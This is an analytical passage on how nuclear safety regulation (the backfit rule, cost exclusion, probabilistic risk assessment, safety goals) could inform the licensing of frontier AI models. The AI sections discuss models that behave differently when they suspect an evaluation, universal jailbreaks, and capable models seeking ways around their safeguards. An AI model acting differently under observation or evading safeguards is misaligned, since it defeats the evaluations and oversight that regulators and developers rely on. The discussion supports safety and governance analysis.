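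Capability tests provide much of the evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Testers give the model tasks that someone would need to complete to cause the harm. Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure shows only that it failed with those instructions, those tools and that amount of effort. Someone else might get more out of it. Testers can partly correct for this by giving the model better tools or extra training, and by using tasks much easier than the ones needed to cause harm. A model that fails the easy tasks probably can't do the hard ones. This gap in difficulty is the nearest equivalent to the margin at Oyster Creek, though nobody can measure it as directly.

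*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an approval process for frontier models based on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. During training, the regulator would list the requirements the model had to meet before release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that it met each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and someone would verify the results. Two of the five main obstacles the paper identifies are writing a complete list of requirements and designing reliable experiments for each. A nuclear applicant can take much of both the list and the experiments from existing rules and engineering codes.

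Some AI bills would require outside audits, which address the problem that the developer controls the evidence. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes how this government institute independently tests leading systems before and after release. An outsider can find out whether the developer ran the tests it reported, left out bad results or stopped testing too early. But if the test itself is poor, an outsider who repeats it will also get an unreliable result.

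### How many trials it takes

A tester may never see a rare failure, but a run of trials without one can still put an upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and each trial is independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 trials is 0.999^3,000, or just under 5%, and it is lower still if p is higher. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

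For small failure rates, the number of failure-free trials needed is about 3 divided by the rate. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million uses takes about three million such trials. One failure in 3,000 trials would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630.

Whether a failure rate of 1 in a million is good enough depends on the harm and on how often people use the model. At that rate, a model that handles 100 million requests a day would fail 100 times a day. That might be tolerable if the failures are rude answers, but not if they are usable instructions for a weapon.

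The trials also have to be independent. If testers write 30 scenarios and reword each one 100 times, but the model reacts the same way to every version of a scenario, the 3,000 trials cover only 30 distinct cases. A record with no failures then shows only that the failure rate is below roughly 1 in 10.

The tests must also resemble real use. Suppose 1% of real requests are of a kind the testers never tried, and the model fails on all of them. Its overall failure rate is then at least 1 in 100, even if it passed three million trials of other kinds. More trials of those kinds would not reveal the problem.

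People who want to cause harm look for the requests that testers missed. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, reported that the institute could still find some way around the safeguards of every system it tested. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method for getting past a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. A failure rate describes this improvement poorly, because the safeguards may work nearly every time until someone finds the method and then fail for everyone who knows it.

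### When a model suspects a test

An AI model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, whereas measuring a steel shell does not change its thickness. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Help Net Security, in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026), reported that the model voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic said this made the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

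Suppose a developer runs 3,000 trials without a failure, the model suspects a test in 96% of them, and it never suspects one in real use. If suspicion changes its behaviour, only the other 120 trials are evidence of how it behaves in real use. Having no failures in 120 trials shows a failure rate below about 1 in 40, not 1 in 1,000. The developer would need 75,000 trials without a failure to show a rate below 1 in 1,000, and 75 million to show one below 1 in a million. These figures also assume that the testers can tell when the model suspects a test, which it may not always reveal.

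The institute's figure does not show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. All 3,000 trials count if the model would have acted the same way without that suspicion. They also count if the model is just as suspicious in ordinary use, because the tests then resemble real use in that respect. The 96% figure is therefore a reason to doubt the test results, but not evidence that the model is dangerous.

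Because a model may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested, it matters a great deal who bears the burden of proof. If the developer must show that its model is safe, it has to explain why the tests are still informative, and the regulator should give them little weight if the developer cannot. If the government must show that the model is dangerous, doubt about the tests helps the developer, because nobody can prove what the model would do when it thinks no one is testing it.

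Developers can try to address the doubt by building tests from records of real use, comparing the model's behaviour when it does and doesn't seem suspicious, and monitoring it after release. But monitoring may get harder too. For *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), a report for the institute, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and other organisations. The report covers audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after incidents, and its subtitle warns that all three may become harder.

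### Licensing without a track record

A defender of the nuclear approach can reply that regulators licensed reactors long before they had good statistics. The siting rules that Van Pelt quoted in 1976 stated that "insufficient experience" had accumulated to write detailed quantitative standards, and directed the agency to compensate with isolated sites or engineered safeguards. The National Academies note that the early deterministic rules rested partly on engineering judgement.

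Engineers relied instead on margin and on defence in depth, which means using several independent layers of protection so that safety never depends on just one. Defence in depth greatly reduces the number of trials needed. Suppose that a disaster can happen only if three safeguards all fail, and each fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times. Testers can show that one safeguard fails less than 1 time in 100 with about 300 clean trials, so they need around 900 trials for all three, not three million. (Their confidence that all three estimates hold falls to about 86%, which a few hundred more trials would correct.)

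The calculation depends heavily on the safeguards failing independently. If 1 in every 100 failures of the first safeguard has a cause that also defeats the other two, all three will fail together about once in 10,000 times, a hundred times more often than if their failures were independent. Nuclear engineers face this problem too, since one flood can disable several pumps.

The risk of safeguards failing together is likely to be greater for AI. A company might train its model to refuse dangerous requests, add a filter that checks the answers, and use another model to watch for suspicious accounts. If all three rely on similar models trained on similar data, the same trick may defeat all three. Someone who steals the model can run it without the filter or the monitoring. Unlike a flood, a sufficiently capable model might also look for ways around its safeguards.

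Margin is harder to transfer to AI. At Oyster Creek, engineers could compare the stress on the shell with the stress that would make it buckle, because both are in the same units and they understand how steel fails. AI developers have no comparable theory of how a model fails, so they cannot say it is twice as safe as it needs to be. They also have less time to learn from experience. Hatz notes that critics of the nuclear comparison point to AI's fast and uncertain development. A reactor may run for forty years, but a company may replace a frontier model within months, and the old model's record may be of little use in judging the new one.

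Reasonable assurance has never required millions of trials, so their absence alone should not stop a regulator from approving a model. The standard works best for AI when a developer can show that a model falls well short of a dangerous ability, because the gap leaves room for error. A claim that a model has the ability but will never misuse it is much harder to support, because the model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test.

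Regulators can also gather evidence gradually. The Code of Federal Regulations lets a company ask to test a reactor at no more than 1% of full power while the hearing on its operating licence continues. At such low power, the reactor produces little heat and builds up radioactive material slowly, so an accident would do less harm. A similar approach for an AI model would be to restrict what it can do at first, for example by keeping it off the internet and away from laboratory equipment. Releasing the model to 1% of its eventual users would be a weaker equivalent, because one of those users could still cause a catastrophe with it.

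## The backfit rule and the exclusion of cost

A reactor may run for decades after the NRC licenses it, and in that time engineers find faults in old designs, accidents elsewhere reveal new dangers, and better equipment becomes available. The NRC may then require the owner to change the design, equipment or procedures of a plant it has already approved, which is called a backfit. Adding a feature to a finished plant usually costs more than including it from the start, and the owner may have to buy electricity elsewhere while the reactor is shut down. In disputes over backfits, the NRC and the courts therefore had to decide whether the cost of a safety measure could count against it. An AI regulator would face the same question if it wanted to require new safeguards on a model already in use.

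### Why the NRC wrote a new rule

The AEC adopted the first backfit rule in 1970. It allowed the agency to require a change that would give "substantial, additional protection", but didn't explain how to decide whether a change met that test. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Regulation Process for Backfitting Changes in Nuclear Plants Has Improved* (1985) that regulators had formally invoked the rule only once. In 1973 the AEC ordered improvements to the protection systems at Indian Point Unit 1, north of New York City, and the company closed the plant rather than pay for them.

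Most backfitting happened informally. NRC staff wrote guides, bulletins and review plans that interpreted the general regulations in detail. Officially, a company could comply with the regulations in some other way. But a company with a nearly finished plant needed an operating licence, and the staff reviewed its application against their latest guidance, not the guidance it had agreed to follow when it got its construction permit years earlier. Following the latest guidance was usually cheaper than delaying the plant to argue. Two utilities, for example, spent about $100,000 per plant on instruments to measure a chemical used to control the nuclear reaction. The agency later decided that the accidents it had worried about posed no significant risk to the public.

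The NRC's senior staff officer said publicly that the agency had as many as 87 ways of passing new requirements to utilities. GAO examined 29 backfits in detail and found that the NRC had imposed 22 of them through staff documents and only seven through new or revised regulations.

Utilities told an NRC task force that they had spent about $2 billion on backfits at 35 of the older plants by the end of 1982, an average of $57.7 million per plant. Spending had already reached $135.8 million at Oyster Creek, where the operator later had to defend the plant's corroded steel shell. The utilities expected to spend about $37 million more on each plant, but nobody had made a comparable estimate of the benefits.

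Much of this money paid for work the owners had already promised to do. At seven plants with good records, about 35% of the spending was to comply with existing requirements, 23% to correct design deficiencies, and 39% to raise safety above the earlier level. GAO thought that bringing a plant into line with its own licence should not count as backfitting.

Some backfits clearly improved safety. Certain boiling water reactors have a doughnut-shaped chamber that captures steam in an accident, and analyses in the 1970s suggested that it might not withstand the stresses. The NRC had all 25 plants of that design modified. But an agency that keeps demanding safety measures can make plants less safe, regardless of cost. One backfit, a revised test for emergency diesel generators, made the generators less reliable, and utilities reported that they were postponing major maintenance to keep up with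 new requirements.

Judge Mikva (1987) recounted in *Union of Concerned Scientists, et al., Petitioners v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the 1970 rule had critics on both sides. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island complained that the rule had not made the NRC systematically consider whether older plants needed improvement. The head of an NRC task force complained that backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars and caused "paralyzing delay".

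### Why the 1985 rule fell

The NRC's new rule took effect in October 1985. A backfit still had to increase protection substantially, but now the increase also had to justify the cost, and the staff had to write an analysis showing that it did. The rule exempted changes needed to bring a plant into compliance or to ensure "no undue risk", the agency's usual phrase for adequate protection.

The NRC created a problem when it stated, in the explanation published with the rule, that those exceptions did not cover "new or modified interpretations" of what counts as no undue risk. Its lawyers confirmed this in court. Owners could not avoid the existing standard by citing cost, but before raising the standard, the NRC would consider whether the gain in safety justified the cost to owners.

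Suppose researchers discover that a valve thought to be reliable is likely to fail in a fire, and no existing requirement calls for a better one. Under the 1985 rule, the NRC would have considered the price of new valves before deciding whether adequate protection now required them. The court struck down the rule because it allowed cost to influence that decision, but did not accept the Union of Concerned Scientists' view that the NRC could never consider cost.

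Mikva started from section 182(a), which mentions health and safety but not cost. He admitted that this did not settle the matter, because the word "adequate" leaves the agency some discretion. But Congress had required cost-benefit analysis by statute as early as 1936, so it knew how to ask for one. He found no indication in the Atomic Energy Act or its history that the agency could consider cost.

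He also relied on exchanges in Congress in 1974, when it was creating the NRC. An industry representative asked for proof that added safety was worth the delay and money. Representative Holifield replied that this would undoubtedly require changing the Act, whereas the bill before him dealt with organisation. The AEC's director of regulation told a senator that safety came first and that "if it costs additional money, it costs additional money". These remarks are not law, but they suggest that Congress, the agency and the industry understood the Act the same way.

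The Fermi 1 decision gave Mikva less support than it first appears to. It concerned money that one company had already spent on one plant, and he conceded that the Supreme Court had not announced a general ban on considering cost. The AEC's Maine Yankee decision was more relevant, because in it the agency refused to balance safety against a plant's benefits.

The court's ban on considering cost covers both setting the standard and applying it to a particular plant, whatever the owner's "pleas of poverty". The 1985 rule broke the ban by allowing cost to be considered in setting the standard, though not in applying it.

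The NRC had no legal duty to require more than adequate protection, so Mikva reasoned that it could choose to require further improvements only when they were worth the cost.

Judge Williams agreed in a separate opinion and gave a practical reason. Some inventions are cheap to build into a new reactor but very expensive to add to an old one. If the NRC could never consider cost, it could not require such an invention in new plants without also requiring it in every old one, which might force some of them to close. If it was unwilling to do that, people living near new plants would go without a worthwhile precaution.

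Williams did not join the ruling on adequate protection. The NRC had defended its use of cost only under section 161, so he thought the court did not need to decide what section 182(a) allowed. He also worried that in a severe energy shortage, closing reactors might cause economic damage that killed more people than the safety measure would save. A total ban on considering cost could then turn the Act into a "suicide pact". He called this scenario remote and noted that Congress could amend the law. His example is persuasive because the economic damage would kill people, so it gives little support to an owner who only wants to spend less.

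### The 1988 rewrite and the 1989 ruling

In June 1988 the NRC reissued the backfit rule, keeping the cost test but limiting it more clearly. A new exception covered decisions "defining or redefining" the level of protection that counts as adequate, so the agency could no longer consider cost in deciding whether the standard required a backfit. Another new paragraph obliged the NRC to order any backfit necessary for adequate protection.

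The Union of Concerned Scientists went back to court, arguing that a promise to ignore cost would not constrain an agency that could still decide, case by case, whether a measure was necessary or merely an improvement. It wanted the rule to include objective criteria for telling the two apart. Mikva (1989), in *Union of Concerned Scientists, Petitioner, v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, writing for a panel with two new members, declined to require such criteria. The Act did not define adequate protection or order the NRC to define it, and the group had conceded that the standard had to evolve with knowledge and technology.

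He also thought that existing requirements would settle most cases. The NRC had explained that the first question about a proposed backfit, and "very often the only decision that need be made", was whether the plant complied with those requirements. If it did not, the agency could order the change without considering cost or deciding what adequate protection meant.

The group's other main complaint was that the cost test was biased. The rule listed the costs of a backfit in detail, including the NRC's own resources, but not the savings from avoiding an accident. Mikva replied that the list was open-ended and already included the change in risk to the public.

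The group also cited two recent decisions as examples of the rule's misuse. The court thought they showed at most that the NRC might misapply the rule in future. It was reviewing only the rule's text, and it left the group free to challenge particular uses. Anyone who suspects the NRC of considering cost in an adequate-protection finding therefore has to show it in a particular decision.

### How the rule works

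Section 50.109 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Backfitting*, still has the structure that the court approved in 1989. The NRC first asks whether a change is a backfit, meaning that it results from a new or amended regulation, or from a new staff interpretation of an old one, issued after a set date such as the grant of the plant's licence. Because the definition includes staff interpretations, the rule covers the informal demands that had caused so much trouble before 1985.

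According to *Backfitting Guidelines*, an NRC handbook (Allison, Conran and Trottier, 1990), the backfit rule does not apply to voluntary measures, requests for information, purely administrative matters or anything a statute specifically requires. It also generally does not apply when the NRC relaxes a requirement.

If the change is a backfit, the NRC must show that the change passes the cost test or that an exception applies.

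| Route | What the NRC must find | Can cost prevent the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-justified improvement | The change would increase protection substantially, and the increase justifies the cost | Yes |
| Compliance | The plant needs the change to meet its licence, the NRC's rules or orders, or the owner's written commitments | No |
| Adequate protection | The plant needs the change to provide adequate protection | No, and the NRC must order it |
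| Redefinition | The NRC is defining or redefining what level of protection is adequate | No |

An improvement must both increase safety substantially and bring enough benefit to justify its cost. A cheap measure that brings only a slight gain in safety therefore fails, even if the gain is worth more than the money. A large gain may also be rejected if the price is enormous. The staff must consider any relevant information, which can include radiation doses to workers, the cost of shutting the plant down, and whether the change would make the plant more complicated to run.

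For the exceptions, the staff instead write a shorter evaluation stating the purpose of the change, the reasons for it, and why the exception applies. In an emergency, the NRC can order the change first and write the evaluation afterwards.

Cost may still be considered, but only in choosing how to achieve adequate protection. If there are several ways to reach the required level, the owner is normally free to choose among them. If the NRC has to prescribe one, it may take cost into account, provided that the method achieves adequate protection. Suppose a flood wall and waterproof pumps would each make a plant safe enough. The NRC could prescribe whichever was cheaper, but it could not accept a lower wall that fell short of adequate protection to save the owner money. The same applies when there are several ways to comply with NRC requirements.

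A company can appeal within the NRC by claiming that a staff demand is really a backfit, or that the staff wrongly used an exception and should have applied the cost test. In surveys from 1989 and 1990, however, companies worried that the NRC would regard them as unresponsive if they appealed, according to Allison and colleagues. The public had no similar route, so only the companies that would have to pay for a measure had a formal way to dispute how the NRC had classified it. The NRC's 1986 procedures did not provide for public comment on backfit decisions, and in 1989 the court rejected the argument that the Act's hearing rights covered those decisions.

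### An invented example

Suppose the NRC is considering a new cooling system for one reactor. Without it, the reactor has a 1 in 1,000 chance, over its remaining life, of an accident that would expose the public to 4 million person-rem. A person-rem is a unit of collective radiation dose, equal to one rem for one person or a tenth of a rem for each of ten people. The new system would cost $30 million and eliminate that chance, averting 4,000 person-rem on average.

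To judge the system as an improvement, the NRC needs to compare the dose it would avert with its cost. The NRC (2022) revised its policy to value each averted person-rem at $5,200 in 2014 dollars. It calculated this figure by multiplying the value of a statistical life ($9.0 million) by the risk of a fatal cancer from one person-rem (5.8 in 10,000) and rounding the result.

The health benefit is therefore 4,000 × $5,200, or $20.8 million. The system would prevent about 2.3 deaths on average. If the $30 million cost is also in 2014 dollars, it exceeds this benefit by $9.2 million, and the system would have to avert about 5,770 person-rem to break even.

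On these figures alone, the system fails the cost test, even if the increase in protection is substantial. The result could change if the system also prevented at least $9.2 million in expected property damage, or if the NRC gave enough weight to benefits it could not price.

Now suppose the NRC finds that the reactor does not provide adequate protection without the new system. The $20.8 million figure no longer matters, and the NRC must order the system even if it costs $300 million. If a different system would also provide adequate protection for $24 million, the owner could ordinarily choose that one. An owner who could not afford either would have to stop running the reactor.

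The reactor, the cooling system and the price are the same in both cases. The outcome depends entirely on whether the reactor is already safe enough, which the calculation cannot determine. At the NRC's previous value of $2,000 per person-rem, set in 1995, the system's calculated benefit would have been only $8 million, but the reactor would have been just as dangerous.

### The orders after Fukushima

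In March 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident, the NRC issued three orders to American plants. One required strategies for coping with earthquakes, floods and other external events more severe than the plants were designed for. Another was the first of the two orders on hardened vents. The third required reliable instruments for monitoring spent fuel pools.

The staff did not prepare a cost analysis for any of the three orders. NRC's *Final Regulations and Orders Directed to Nuclear Power Reactors*, a table of such cases, gives the reasons. The Commission found the coping strategies and the vents necessary for adequate protection. It exempted the pool instruments order from the backfit rule itself, calling the order a "highly exceptional action" based on the lessons of Fukushima.

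The exemption fits awkwardly with the two-tier scheme. The Commission did not base the order on a finding that plants without the instruments lacked adequate protection, nor did it show that the instruments were worth their cost. But the Act allows, and does not require, the Commission to consider cost when it goes beyond adequate protection, so it could waive its own cost test to demand more safety. It could not have exempted owners from a measure that adequate protection required, because the Act itself imposes that duty.

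The Commission's 2013 vent order added a requirement for vents that work during a severe accident, which the Commission treated as a cost-justified improvement. But according to NRC's *List of Regulatory Actions That Rely Upon the Qualitative Consideration of Factors*, the quantified costs exceeded the quantified benefits by $50 million to $77 million for one type of containment and by $45 million to $100 million for the other. The requirement passed because of benefits that the staff did not price, including defence in depth and better control of hydrogen, so the cost test leaves the agency a good deal of judgement too.

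The staff had also recommended filters to trap much of the radioactive material before gas left through the vents. They proposed them as a cost-justified improvement, again relying partly on benefits they could not price. In 2013 the Commission declined to order filters and asked the staff to study filtering as part of a possible new rule. It ended that work in 2015 without requiring them.

Because the Commission had not found filters necessary for adequate protection, it could treat their cost as a reason not to require them. Someone who thinks an unfiltered release would leave the public inadequately protected should therefore object to that judgment, not to the cost estimates.

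### How often the NRC uses each route

The NRC compiled its list of past determinations to show where its staff had relied on benefits they could not quantify. The list covers the four Fukushima orders, 25 rules published or considered between 2004 and 2013, and seven other actions, such as letters to plant owners and guidance documents.

| Determination | Orders | Rules | Other actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
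| Adequate protection | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Cost-justified improvement | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Compliance | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Exemption from the backfit rule | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Not a backfit | 0 | 18 | 3 |
| None recorded | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The counts are slightly simplified. For five of the rules and one of the other actions, the determination applied to only part of the measure, and the rest was not a backfit. The list also records the 2013 vent order only as a cost-justified improvement, although part of the order rested on adequate protection. The Commission refused to approve one of the rules and one of the letters.

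Most of the rules were not backfits, so the NRC did not have to choose between adequate protection and the cost test. Where it did, it used each five times. The staff selected actions whose benefits were hard to quantify, so these proportions may not hold for the agency's decisions in general.

The NRC's table of measures issued without a backfit analysis lists 34 rules from 2010 to 2014. Only one relied on adequate protection, and only for a single change to engineering code requirements. The others mostly dealt with fees, voluntary options, procedures and other matters outside the backfit rule.

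Compliance appears only once in the list of determinations, though the NRC had told the court that compliance was often the only question. The two are compatible because whether a plant meets its licence usually concerns that plant alone, while most entries on the list are rules for many plants or other licence holders.

All three rules that relied on adequate protection concerned security. They covered the kind of attack that plants must be able to resist, the secrecy of security information, and guards' weapons and background checks. A fourth security rule, for power reactors, went through the cost test instead. It had the highest net cost of any rule for which the NRC gives figures, at $590 million to $857 million. The staff lacked the information and models to fully quantify the reduction in risk, but they judged that the rule would give more assurance against a release of radiation.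 They gave a similar justification for a rule on drug testing and fitness for duty, which had a net cost of $445 million to $694 million.

### Whether cost comes back in

The NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, but the people who decide usually know what a measure would cost. A commissioner who thinks $30 million is too much for a new cooling system can conclude that the reactor is already safe enough without it. The system then counts as an improvement beyond adequate protection and fails the cost test. The official record would contain an argument about safety, and the commissioner might not notice that the price had influenced it.

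This is essentially what the Union of Concerned Scientists feared in 1989. Without a number or fixed criteria to define adequate protection, an outsider will often find it hard to show that the agency misclassified a measure as necessary for adequate protection or as going beyond it.

The ban on considering cost may make the NRC slower to find new precautions necessary for adequate protection. Once it finds a precaution necessary, it must order it at every plant that needs it, however expensive that is. Officials who want the precaution only where it is fairly cheap therefore have another reason to call it an improvement instead.

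The NRC's records do not settle whether cost influences which measures it considers necessary for adequate protection. The agency sometimes imposes costly measures whose quantified benefits fall short of their cost, as it did with the severe-accident vents and the expensive security rule. But it had already classified those measures as improvements subject to the cost test, so its decision to impose them is little evidence of whether cost influenced the classification. The security rules offer some evidence that it did, since the most expensive one went through the cost test while cheaper ones counted as adequate protection. However, the rules dealt with different risks, which could explain the difference. Better evidence would be two measures that reduced similar risks by similar amounts, where the NRC found only the cheap one necessary.

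Even if cost has some hidden influence, the ban still limits the arguments people can make. An owner cannot argue that a necessary precaution is too expensive, and the NRC cannot give that as its reason for not requiring it. Its commissioners have to maintain that the plant is safe enough without the precaution, and engineers, opponents and judges can examine that claim. A court struck down the 1985 rule because the agency had said openly that it would consider cost. The ban gives less protection against an unstated reluctance to spend the industry's money, which is much harder to challenge.

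The NRC can also consider cost when it removes old requirements. The backfit rule generally does not cover relaxations, so it does not require the NRC to show that the savings from loosening a requirement justify the loss of protection. The requirements that remain must still provide adequate protection.

In June 2026 the NRC proposed major changes to its security rules. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), the aim was "simply to save reactor owners money", and plants would become more vulnerable to attack. The NRC (2026) described the changes as a way to address credible risks and reduce unnecessary burdens while keeping strong protection. The agency is allowed to save owners money on precautions beyond adequate protection. A desire to cut costs therefore doesn't settle the main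 dispute, which is whether the remaining security would be adequate.

The NRC followed in July with a comprehensive licensing proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. It responds to a May 2025 executive order to set "stringent thresholds" for requiring design changes once construction is under way. The new thresholds would apply to plants that use a certified design or a manufacturing licence under Parts 52 and 53, two of the NRC's licensing routes. The agency estimated that the whole proposal would save it and the industry $1.86 billion before discounting, and said it had considered the economic and national security benefits of more nuclear power. The proposal was apparently still pending in late October, when Hale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, described a different measure as the first major change to reactor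 regulations that the NRC had completed under the order.

One part of the proposal comes close to what the court prohibited in 1987. The NRC would keep its preference for sites with few people nearby, but allow reactors in more populated areas if a comparison of the risks and benefits to society justified it. The agency can probably make that comparison when choosing among sites that all provide adequate protection. If it used the benefits to decide whether a site was safe enough, it would be doing what the AEC refused to do in the Maine Yankee case.

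## The numbers nuclear regulation uses and what they do not decide

Adequate protection has no set number, and the NRC has declined to let the risk figures it routinely uses define the standard. NRC engineers estimate how often a reactor core might melt and compare the danger to a plant's neighbours with the danger of dying in an ordinary accident. These figures came into use only after the AEC and the NRC had been licensing reactors for about two decades.

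### Designing against chosen accidents

The NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, summarises a March 1956 letter to Congress in which the AEC explained its approach to safety. The AEC thought safety depended on recognising every accident that could release unsafe amounts of radioactive material, making such accidents acceptably unlikely, and protecting the public through containment and distance if one happened anyway. Making accidents "acceptably unlikely" implies a probability, but nobody could yet calculate one.

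Engineers therefore used the deterministic method that produced most of the early rules. They chose a set of severe but believable accidents, known as design-basis accidents, and designed the plant to withstand each one. A standard example is the sudden break of a large pipe that carries cooling water. The designer assumes the pipe has broken, without estimating how often such pipes break, and calculates whether the emergency cooling will stop the fuel from overheating.

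Engineers allowed for what they did not know by making pessimistic assumptions and leaving safety margins, like the one in the shell at Oyster Creek. They also used redundancy, so that the cooling would still work if one pump failed to start. Defence in depth went beyond backup equipment. The National Academies count physical barriers, access controls and emergency response among its layers.

The method used many numbers, such as limits on temperature, pressure and dose, but none gave the likelihood of an accident. It also depended on choosing the right accidents. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open rather than a large pipe breaking, and operators who misunderstood their instruments cut back the emergency cooling. In 1985 the NRC issued a separate policy for accidents worse than the design basis, the *Policy Statement on Severe Reactor Accidents Regarding Future Designs and Existing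 Plants*.

### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

People proposed numerical limits before anyone could check whether a plant met them. In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority suggested judging reactors by the frequency and size of their possible accidents. In 1973 the AEC's staff suggested limiting serious accidents to less than one per million years of reactor operation. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* provided a method for estimating such frequencies in October 1975, nineteen years after the AEC issued the construction permit for Fermi 1.

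The method, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), breaks an accident down into a chain of simpler failures. Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity supply once every 20 years, a frequency of 0.05 per year. Two backup generators should then power the cooling pumps. If both fail, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam can cool the core until workers restore power. If that pump fails too, the core melts, and only the containment can keep radioactive material from reaching the public.

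The analysts need a probability for each failure. Suppose each generator fails independently in 5 of every 100 tests. Both would then fail by coincidence 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of the time. If a shared cause, such as contaminated fuel, disables both another 0.0075 of the time, the total is 0.01, or 1 in 100. Three-quarters of that total comes from the shared cause, so a third generator running on the same fuel would help little.

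If the steam pump and the containment each fail 1 time in 10 when needed, the possible outcomes form an event tree, with one row for each path through it:

| Generators | Steam pump | Containment | Outcome | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Work | Not needed | Not needed | Core intact | 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495 |
| Fail | Works | Not needed | Core intact | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.00045 |
| Fail | Fails | Holds | Core damage, little release | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.000045 |
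| Fail | Fails | Fails | Core damage, large release | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000005 |

The last two rows add up to a core damage frequency of 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000 per year. The analysts repeat the calculation for burst pipes, fires, earthquakes and other starting events, and add up the results. They can then estimate where the wind would carry a release and how many people would leave in time. If a large release gave the average person living within a mile a 1 in 50 chance of dying soon afterwards, that person's risk from these power failures would be 1 in 10 million per year.

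The frequency in the last row is too low to measure directly, because a fleet of 100 such reactors would produce one large release of this kind every 2,000 years on average. PRA instead estimates it from events that are common enough to count, such as power cuts and failed generator tests. PRA is less reliable where there are few events to count, as with containment failures.

In 1987 the NRC's expert advisory committee on reactor safety warned that PRA could not predict risk precisely. The data varied and might not apply to the plant in question, engineers did not fully understand some of the physics, and every analysis left something out. In the invented plant, for example, if the steam pump really fails 3 times in 10, the core damage frequency triples to 1.5 in 10,000 per year.

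*Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the 1975 study's executive summary described reactor accidents as less likely than fires, plane crashes and natural disasters, and less serious in their consequences. Critics objected, and the NRC eventually withdrew its approval of the summary. The General Accounting Office welcomed the study's method but warned against making it "the sole or primary basis for regulatory decisions". According to later analysis, the study itself had correctly pointed to the type of risk that led to Three Mile Island.

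### The 1986 safety goals

After Three Mile Island, the presidential commission on the accident urged the NRC to state more clearly how safe it wanted reactors to be. The advisory committee produced a trial set of numerical goals in 1980 and described choosing them as a mainly social and political task. The proposals that followed support this view, since their proponents had the same engineering knowledge but differed by a factor of ten. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, suggested limiting the yearly risk of death for the most exposed neighbour to 1 in 100,000. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute proposed an upper bound of 1 in 10,000, about the level of risk that people accept in everyday life.

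The Commission settled on its goals in August 1986. The first says that a nuclear plant should add "no significant additional risk to life and health" for any individual. The second says that the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other viable ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks. Two numerical objectives support them:

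- For the average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

Industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020 converts these percentages into yearly probabilities of 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for fatal cancer. Dividing by 0.1% gives the yearly background risks, 5 in 10,000 for fatal accidents and 2 in 1,000 for fatal cancer. In a town of 10,000 people, about 20 would die of cancer each year without the plant, and the goal would allow the plant to cause one more death every 50 years.

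Because both objectives are averages per person, they do not limit the total number of deaths. If a million people lived within ten miles, the same cancer objective would allow two deaths a year. The advisory committee pointed out that this was really a goal for individual risk, since it did not depend on how many people were affected.

The goals also leave out two serious dangers, sabotage and contaminated land. The Commission excluded sabotage from the 1983 version because it saw no basis for measuring the risk, though it intended to keep that risk very low by other means. Neither objective covers contaminated land, which the NRC's staff recognised after Chernobyl as a major cost to society. In 2000 the staff advised against a numerical goal for land contamination because their tools for estimating it were too weak. After Fukushima the Commission considered economic harm again, and in 2013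 it ruled that such harm should not have the same regulatory standing as adequate protection.

### Core damage and Regulatory Guide 1.174

Checking whether a single plant meets the health objectives requires modelling weather, evacuation and radiation doses as well as the reactor, so the NRC looked for simpler figures to use instead. A draft of the goals had included a limit on large-scale core melts of 1 in 10,000 per year of reactor operation. The Commission dropped the limit from the 1986 statement, but in 1990 it called the same figure "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging rules on accident prevention. For a fleet of 100 reactors, this equals an average of one large-scale core melt per century.

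The 1986 statement also proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it didn't define a large release. The staff worked on a definition for several years, but every one they tried would have made the guideline far stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to represent. The Commission let them stop in 1993.

They later replaced it with the frequency of a large *early* release, one that happens before people nearby have time to evacuate effectively. The guideline is 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, which the staff derived from existing risk studies as the frequency needed to meet the objective for prompt deaths. This frequency matches the objective if such a release would give the average close neighbour a 1 in 20 chance of dying, since 1 in 100,000 multiplied by 1 in 20 is 5 in 10 million.

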